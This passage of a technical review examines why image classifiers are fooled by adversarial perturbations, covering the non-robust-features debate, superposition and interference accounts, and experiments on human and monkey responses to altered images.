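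Salvatore and colleagues think networks will probably need lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds to become fully robust. But none of their 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so the training that made some of them robust could have lowered it as a side effect. To test whether lowering the dimension makes networks robust, researchers would have to lower it directly and then attack the network, much as Shao and colleagues did with frequency preferences.

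## Predictive features people do not use, and features that interfere

In the geometric explanation, a perturbation only has to move the image into a nearby region with another label, and its pattern doesn't have to mean anything. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many perturbations contain patterns that predict the attacker's target class in ordinary photographs, although people don't use them. High-frequency texture would be one such pattern, which makes the frequency explanation a special case of this one.

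### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, which means that it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation δ within the budget.
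- A useful feature is non-robust if it doesn't meet the second condition for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose the strength of a coarse pattern averages +3 in dogs and −3 in cats, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. Dividing the strength by 5 gives it a variance of 1 and a usefulness of 0.6. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can lower this usefulness by 0.5/5, to 0.5, so the feature is robust. Suppose a fine pattern is a hundred times fainter, with averages of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Its usefulness is also 0.6, but the same attack lowers it by 0.5/0.05, to −9.4, so the pattern then strongly indicates the wrong class.

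Nothing in ordinary training discourages a classifier from using the faint, fine pattern. If the classes have bell-shaped distributions, the best classifier weights each pattern by its average divided by its variance, which gives about 0.19 for the coarse pattern and 19 for the fine one. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for small budgets and a slightly simplified version of this problem, that adversarial training replaces each variance s² with ½s² + c + √(cs² + ¼s⁴), where c tends to grow with the budget. If c is 0.01, the weight on the fine pattern falls from 19 to 2, while the weight on the coarse one hardly changes. The ordinary classifier's boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but the tilt comes from real information about the class instead of overfitting.

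### Pictures rebuilt without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on pictures without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Record the network's last hidden layer for a training picture, such as a dog.
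2. Start from another training picture, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels until that layer responds as it did to the dog.
3. Label the result "dog".

The rebuilt picture should contain the dog features that the robust network uses. Anything left over from the starting picture is unrelated to the label. For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary network to rebuild another set. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on normal pictures.

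| Training | Unaltered images | l2 attack at 0.25 | l2 attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, normal pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the pictures therefore made an ordinarily trained network much more robust. The researchers ran the attack for up to 2,500 steps and the accuracy levelled off, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the gain. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the pictures.

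But the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because of overfitting and the unusual look of the rebuilt pictures. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained this way scored 77.3% on its own training pictures, 62.5% on new rebuilt pictures and 48.3% on normal ones. The robustness also came indirectly from adversarial training, so the experiment shows that the data matter but not how to avoid that training.

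### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels but left the pictures looking almost the same. They altered each training picture, by an l2 distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabeled the picture as that class and trained a new network on only these pictures. They chose the wrong class at random in one version, and in the other always used the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat".

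The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, such as birds and fish.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the "next class" pictures would call every bird a cat and score 0%. The network labelled birds correctly far more often, though it had never seen a bird labelled "bird". It gave the label that training had paired with the visible content, such as "cat" for a bird, only 16.2% of the time. It must have learned what birds look like from faint changes to pictures of other things.

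When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so without useful non-robust patterns, it learned from the visible content.

The result rules out the idea that standard attacks exploit only accidents of one network. Suppose the original network relied on a pattern that went with cats only by chance in its training set. The attack would add that pattern to images of birds, and a new network would learn to look for it, but this would not help it recognize cats in normal images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument on behalf of the original team. The networks also scored 44% and 55% on a newer CIFAR-10 test set, so the patterns are not peculiar to the original test set.

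The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code.

The version with random labels is the weaker evidence. A perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen visible cat features, and when the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from those features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. With the "next class" pictures, it reached only 6.8%, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer.

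*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on those pictures, labeled with the first network's wrong answers, reached 49.7%. In his view, both experiments pass one network's knowledge to another through its mistakes. The original team agreed, but pointed out that the new network can only do well if that knowledge consists of useful features. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and the new network would learn that green suggests frogs. So learning from mistakes is not by itself evidence of features that people overlook. That evidence comes from the "next class" version, in which the visible features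 are misleading.

### Attacks that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a way to build perturbations that carry no useful features. At each step, the attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten separately trained networks on the correct class. This should remove any pattern that CIFAR-10 networks generally use. Nakkiran tested whether the images fooled another network, then repeated the "next class" experiment with them.

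| Attack | Fooled the target | Fooled a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the target network almost every time, but a new network learned nothing about the real classes from its perturbations. Even with the standard l∞ attack, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, unlike the one that Ilyas and colleagues trained. How much a network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the attack.

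Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Every picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer for almost every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

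The original team replied that their claim, that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, was never meant to rule out such flaws. If the claim is right, removing every flaw of Nakkiran's kind would not remove adversarial images. Stopping a network from using non-robust features probably wouldn't remove them either, since Nakkiran's attack worked on 98.6% of pictures at the usual budget.

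In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) also objected to the definition of a useful non-robust feature, which depends on which functions count as features. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a faint, useless one meets the definition. In the example with dogs and cats, an equal mixture of the coarse pattern and faint random noise has a usefulness of 0.42, which an attack can lower to about −6.6. But such a mixture can't explain the "next class" result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part, and a model would learn the wrong label from the useful part.

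### How fine detail fits in

A pattern is non-robust if it is faint compared with the perturbation budget, whatever its frequency. Fine waves are more likely to be non-robust because they are fainter than coarse ones in photographs, but a faint, gradual shading that predicted the label would also be non-robust.

Goh looked for non-robust features among simple linear ones, using the main directions in which CIFAR-10's images of frogs and trucks vary. The fine-grained directions were less robust than the coarse ones, as expected, but they were also less useful. No single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust, so he built such a feature by adding many weak ones together. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05, their sum has a usefulness of 100 × 0.05/√100, or 0.5. Fine detail suits this construction because a picture contains so many fine waves. On this view,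 a network can rely on many weak features together without depending on any particular fine texture.

*Distill*'s commentators also cited the finding that networks can classify ImageNet photographs from high frequencies alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as another example of useful features that look meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may be unable to grasp high-frequency features spread across a whole image. But the relabelling experiment did not separate the frequencies in its perturbations, so it can't show which ones the new network learned from. Limiting the perturbations to one frequency band at a time would test this directly.

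### More features than dimensions

Some adversarial images may come from how a network stores its features, even if each feature is sound. Many researchers think of a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's responses. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. They called this superposition and suggested a link with adversarial examples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call it superposition only if each feature can still be read back with reasonable accuracy.

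Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features: fur as (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and wings as (0.71, 0.71). A picture with a wing of strength 0.14 gives the response (0.1, 0.1). So does a picture with no wing but with fur and wheels at 0.1 each. Later layers receive the same input in both cases, so an attacker who slightly raises fur and wheels also activates "wing".

In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

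aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

Interference in a feature's reading is the sum of the small contributions from other features that overlap with it. It does little harm on normal pictures because few features are present at once (fur rarely appears with wheels, for example), and a network can learn to ignore weak readings. An attacker can make the interference too large to ignore by activating many features together. If 200 features each overlap with "wing" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the wing reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real wing would.

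### Toy models with controlled interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. When features are rarely present, sharing dimensions adds little reconstruction error, so the network stores more of them. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity and attacked each with l2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

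One dip occurred where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, with positive values in a dimension representing one feature and negative values the other. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, which may leave an attacker with fewer overlapping features to combine.

Adversarial training reduced superposition at any given sparsity, and the average overlap was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The robust networks also withstood attacks better than their superposition alone would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

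Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), which first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input number was evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct class after an attack and count only real errors. The network was linear and compressed the input to m dimensions, with m smaller than k.

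For such a network, the weights determine the most effective l2 perturbation. If W maps the input to the hidden response, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the original and target classes, a perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by (w_t − w_s) · Wδ. For a given l2 norm, this change is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). That perturbation raises or lowers the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes unrelated to either one.

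Perturbations from projected gradient descent matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But this is weak evidence about superposition, because a gradient attack on a linear network would follow the formula however the features were arranged. Removing the overlap gave better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

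### Interference in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so its superposition is hard to measure. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's response from a small number of learned features. They applied them to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the responses of more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of active features, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

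Adversarial images also activated more features than normal ones. In the last group of layers, normal images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. The fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128. An autoencoder might need extra features to represent any response unlike those it was trained on, so the increase may not come from interference.

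Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether robustness changed as a result. Their experiments with toy models suggest that superposition causes vulnerability, but the ResNet-18 results show only that adversarial training changes a stand-in for superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by studying the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on four image collections and narrowed the layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

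On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The two-dimensional network was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. Without any narrowing, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in the responses from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

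These correlations describe how an attack changes the scores, but not how large the attack has to be. In a network with two dimensions, an attack has to change the other classes' scores because ten directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane. The attack might still succeed if they could be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

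### Transfer, noise and training on adversarial images

Both accounts can explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on "next class" pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since they did not transfer to other networks and networks learned nothing from them.

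If interference is the cause, attacks should transfer only between networks that arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training toy networks from different random starting points. When the input features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When every feature tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. The vision transformers also arranged their classes similarly across training runs, with cats near dogs, for example. Interference can therefore produce attacks that transfer and attacks that don't, which may explain some of Nakkiran's attacks.

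The accounts differ more over why perturbations look like noise. If perturbations consist of non-robust features, they are meaningful patterns that people can't read. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that an attack activates many unrelated features, each of which might be recognisable alone, and that the mixture looks random. Neither account requires the perturbation to be fine-grained. A mixture of coarse features would look like blotches, and attacks restricted to coarse waves do work. Under either account, explaining why most perturbations are fine also requires the fact that photographs contain many faint, fine patterns.

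The hardest result for interference to explain is that a network trained on relabelled adversarial images can learn to classify ordinary ones, which Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts directly. In the example with three features, an attacker turns a picture into a "wing" by adding a little fur and a little wheel. A new network trained on many such pictures would learn that fur and wheels together mean "wing", which wouldn't help it recognise a real wing. The training would help only if the new network's features overlapped in much the same way, so that the added fur and wheels also activated its wing feature. Gorton and Lewis say that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test whether a network can learn the real classes from them.

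Adversarial training with correct labels doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. Both predict somewhat lower accuracy on normal pictures, either because the network stops using predictive features or because it can store fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis found that this training reduces superposition, which also fits both accounts, since a network that stops using non-robust features has fewer features to store.

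## How people respond to adversarial images

The frequency explanation and the account by Ilyas and colleagues both assume that the patterns that fool networks hardly affect people. Several experiments have tested this, but not all measured the same thing. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog towards "cat", the change might make people slightly more likely to answer "cat" while they still see a dog, or it might help them guess that a machine answered "cat". It might also make them see a cat, which is the only one of these effects that would match what the attack does to a network.

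### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns to interrupt the brain's processing of it. The participant chose between the two classes in the pair. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and people could notice them.

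Each perturbation had to fool ten CNNs at once, because the researchers hoped it would then affect people too. They also gave some of the CNNs an initial layer that blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength and general appearance but stopped it from fooling networks.

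Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) put the drop in accuracy from unaltered to adversarial pictures at less than 10% in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to recognise. The effect was clear only when people answered quickly. Given unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

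Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often disrupted edges with mid-frequency patterns, strengthened edges, or changed textures. They did not test which of these changes influenced people.

### A slight preference with unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. The 389 participants saw two copies of the same picture, each altered towards a different class, and were asked which copy looked more like one of those classes. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), one copy of an omelette photograph is altered towards "truck" and the other towards "cat", and the question is "Which is more cat-like?" Because both copies show the same omelette, even a weak influence from the perturbation can show up in the answers.

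With perturbations limited to 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, people chose it about 6 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

Two similar experiments also found a preference. In the first, 396 people compared an adversarial picture with a copy whose perturbation was flipped left to right. In the second, 389 people compared a picture altered to look more like its own class with one altered to look less like it. People might have been choosing the more distorted picture in the first experiment and the sharper one in the second. Neither tendency can explain the omelette result, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class the question named.

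Despite this preference, people usually still recognized the original object, and they made few errors when classifying single pictures, even with a perturbation of 16/255. Larger perturbations may also cause errors by hiding important details. In a version of the cat and dog task with no time limit and a perturbation of 32/255, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures.

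### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people, and each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as objects. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

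Dujmović and colleagues objected that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often people agree with the machine. In the version with 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. This method would count 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the machine. The reported figures were 88% when people guessed the machine's label and 90% when they named the picture themselves, but none of these 335 people agreed with the machine on as many as half of the pictures.

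Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Pictures | Number of choices | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random alternative label | 2 | 50% | 74.2% |
| Fooling images, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Fooling images, with all the labels | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% |
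| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 50% | 59.6% |

How often people agreed with the network also depended on which other labels they could choose. One fooling image, which a network called a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which could also fit the curve. Across ten pictures with similarly plausible alternatives, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%, apparently because people could rule out labels that didn't fit a picture's colours or simple shapes. When the researchers used gradients to turn random pixels into new fooling images, agreement fell to chance.

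Even a correct guess doesn't mean someone sees the object. Zhou and Firestone compare guessing correctly to noticing that a cloud looks like a dog without mistaking it for one. They doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda picture, but suggested that the eye's limited sensitivity may be the reason, rather than how people recognise objects. This is plausible for faint, fine patterns, which need more contrast to be visible. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same method produced some pictures that people could interpret and some that they couldn't. They think networks often rely on patterns that people can see but ignore.

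### Changes that people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found perturbations that strongly changed people's answers. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They generated each perturbation using a version of ResNet-50, with an l2 budget of up to 30 in most tests.

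Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a perturbation budget of 30 no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of that animal within the same budget had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations disrupted answers, so the effect wasn't limited to brief glimpses.

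These changes are small compared with the typical l2 distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures, but they are much larger than those in ordinary attacks. In a 224-pixel picture, an l2 limit of 30 allows an average change of about 20/255 per value. An attack that changes each value by at most 4/255 can't exceed an l2 size of 6.1.

A budget of 30 is also large enough to draw a new object. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. The noise contained no animal, so the perturbation must have supplied what people recognised. *L-WISE* (2024), which used similar methods to make pictures easier to recognise, shows an example where a second antelope seems to appear in the foreground.

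People who name the new animal may therefore be describing the picture correctly. The experiment shows that a perturbation with a modest l2 size can change what people see, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes as ordinary networks. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested a different question, whether people notice that an image has been altered. It used six attacks that had no fixed limit on the size of the change, and people noticed the alterations made by all of them.

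### Why robust networks affect people more

An adversarial attack mostly changes the patterns that most affect a network's answer for a given size of perturbation. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, adversarial training cut the weight of the faint, fine pattern from 100 times that of the strong, coarse one to about 11 times. The most effective l2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, so after this training an attack of the same size changes the coarse pattern about nine times as much. If people rely on the coarse pattern, an attack on the adversarially trained network will affect them more than an attack on the original.

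Real networks have many more patterns, but the same reasoning fits Gaziv and colleagues' results. Adversarial training makes networks use contours more in some tests, so an attacker has to change contours that people also use. Perturbations from networks trained with a budget of 3 affected people more than those from networks trained with a budget of 1. A budget of 10 affected people no more than a budget of 3, so increasing the budget did not keep bringing the network closer to people.

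Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar difference between a CNN and a network that used self-attention, as transformers do. They had not chosen either network for its robustness. Both classified about 86% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the self-attention network had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% compared with 41.7%). The researchers used each network to alter the same picture towards the same class, with a limit of 16/255, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. People preferred the self-attention network's version by 10 to 13 percentage points.

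The self-attention network's perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with the stronger edges. But the correlation was only 0.16, and the networks differed in other ways, so shape bias may not be the cause. Restricting the perturbations to one frequency band at a time would show whether people were responding to the coarse or fine parts, but none of these experiments did this.

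Robust networks still differ from people in many respects. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks matched recordings from monkey visual cortex no better than ordinary networks did. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared robust networks with people directly. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes without a time limit.

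The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one network, they disagreed with the other. But a network that classified pictures as people do would have scored far above the others, and none did. People were not just guessing, since the majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3%.

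### Attacking a brain without its gradients

An attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain. Comparing people with the attacked network on the same picture may therefore overstate people's robustness. A fairer comparison is with a second network whose gradients the attacker did not use. By that standard, people still did much better than the network in the omelette experiment. The difference was smaller when the perturbations came from a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues found that people then typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

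Some attacks need only a network's answers, but they would be impractical on people. The coarse-wave version that Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested took a median of 1,128 queries per picture. At two seconds per answer, a person would have to judge variations of one picture for about 38 minutes, without becoming tired or remembering the original.

Researchers can instead train a network to predict brain activity and then attack that network. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, did this for 21 recording sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to whole objects:

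1. Use the network's gradients to design perturbations that should change the response at each site.
2. Show the altered and unaltered pictures to the monkey and record the real responses.
3. Train the network further on these responses.
4. Repeat with new pictures over six days.

The attack became more effective as the network improved. With an l2 budget of 1, the change in the real responses grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The network was still an imperfect model of the brain, so a better attack might have found the sites more sensitive. The experiment measured responses at individual sites, not whether the monkey recognised the object. The combined activity of many neurons could still identify a dog even if one site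 responded abnormally.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly imperceptible changes to pictures strongly increased activity at chosen sites in monkey brains and affected other recorded sites much less. The effects were smaller than the network had predicted, so even this attack relied on an inexact model of the brain. Researchers have less direct access to human brains. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes attacks on networks fitted to human brain scans, but notes that the effect of such perturbations on real brain responses is unknown.

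Tests with pictures made to divide robust networks suggest how much this lack of access could matter. The four networks agreed with people only about half the time on pictures designed to expose their own disagreements, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed for other networks. Attacking a system directly can therefore reveal errors that attacks on similar systems miss. People may have comparable weaknesses, perhaps different ones in each person, that nobody has been able to search for directly.
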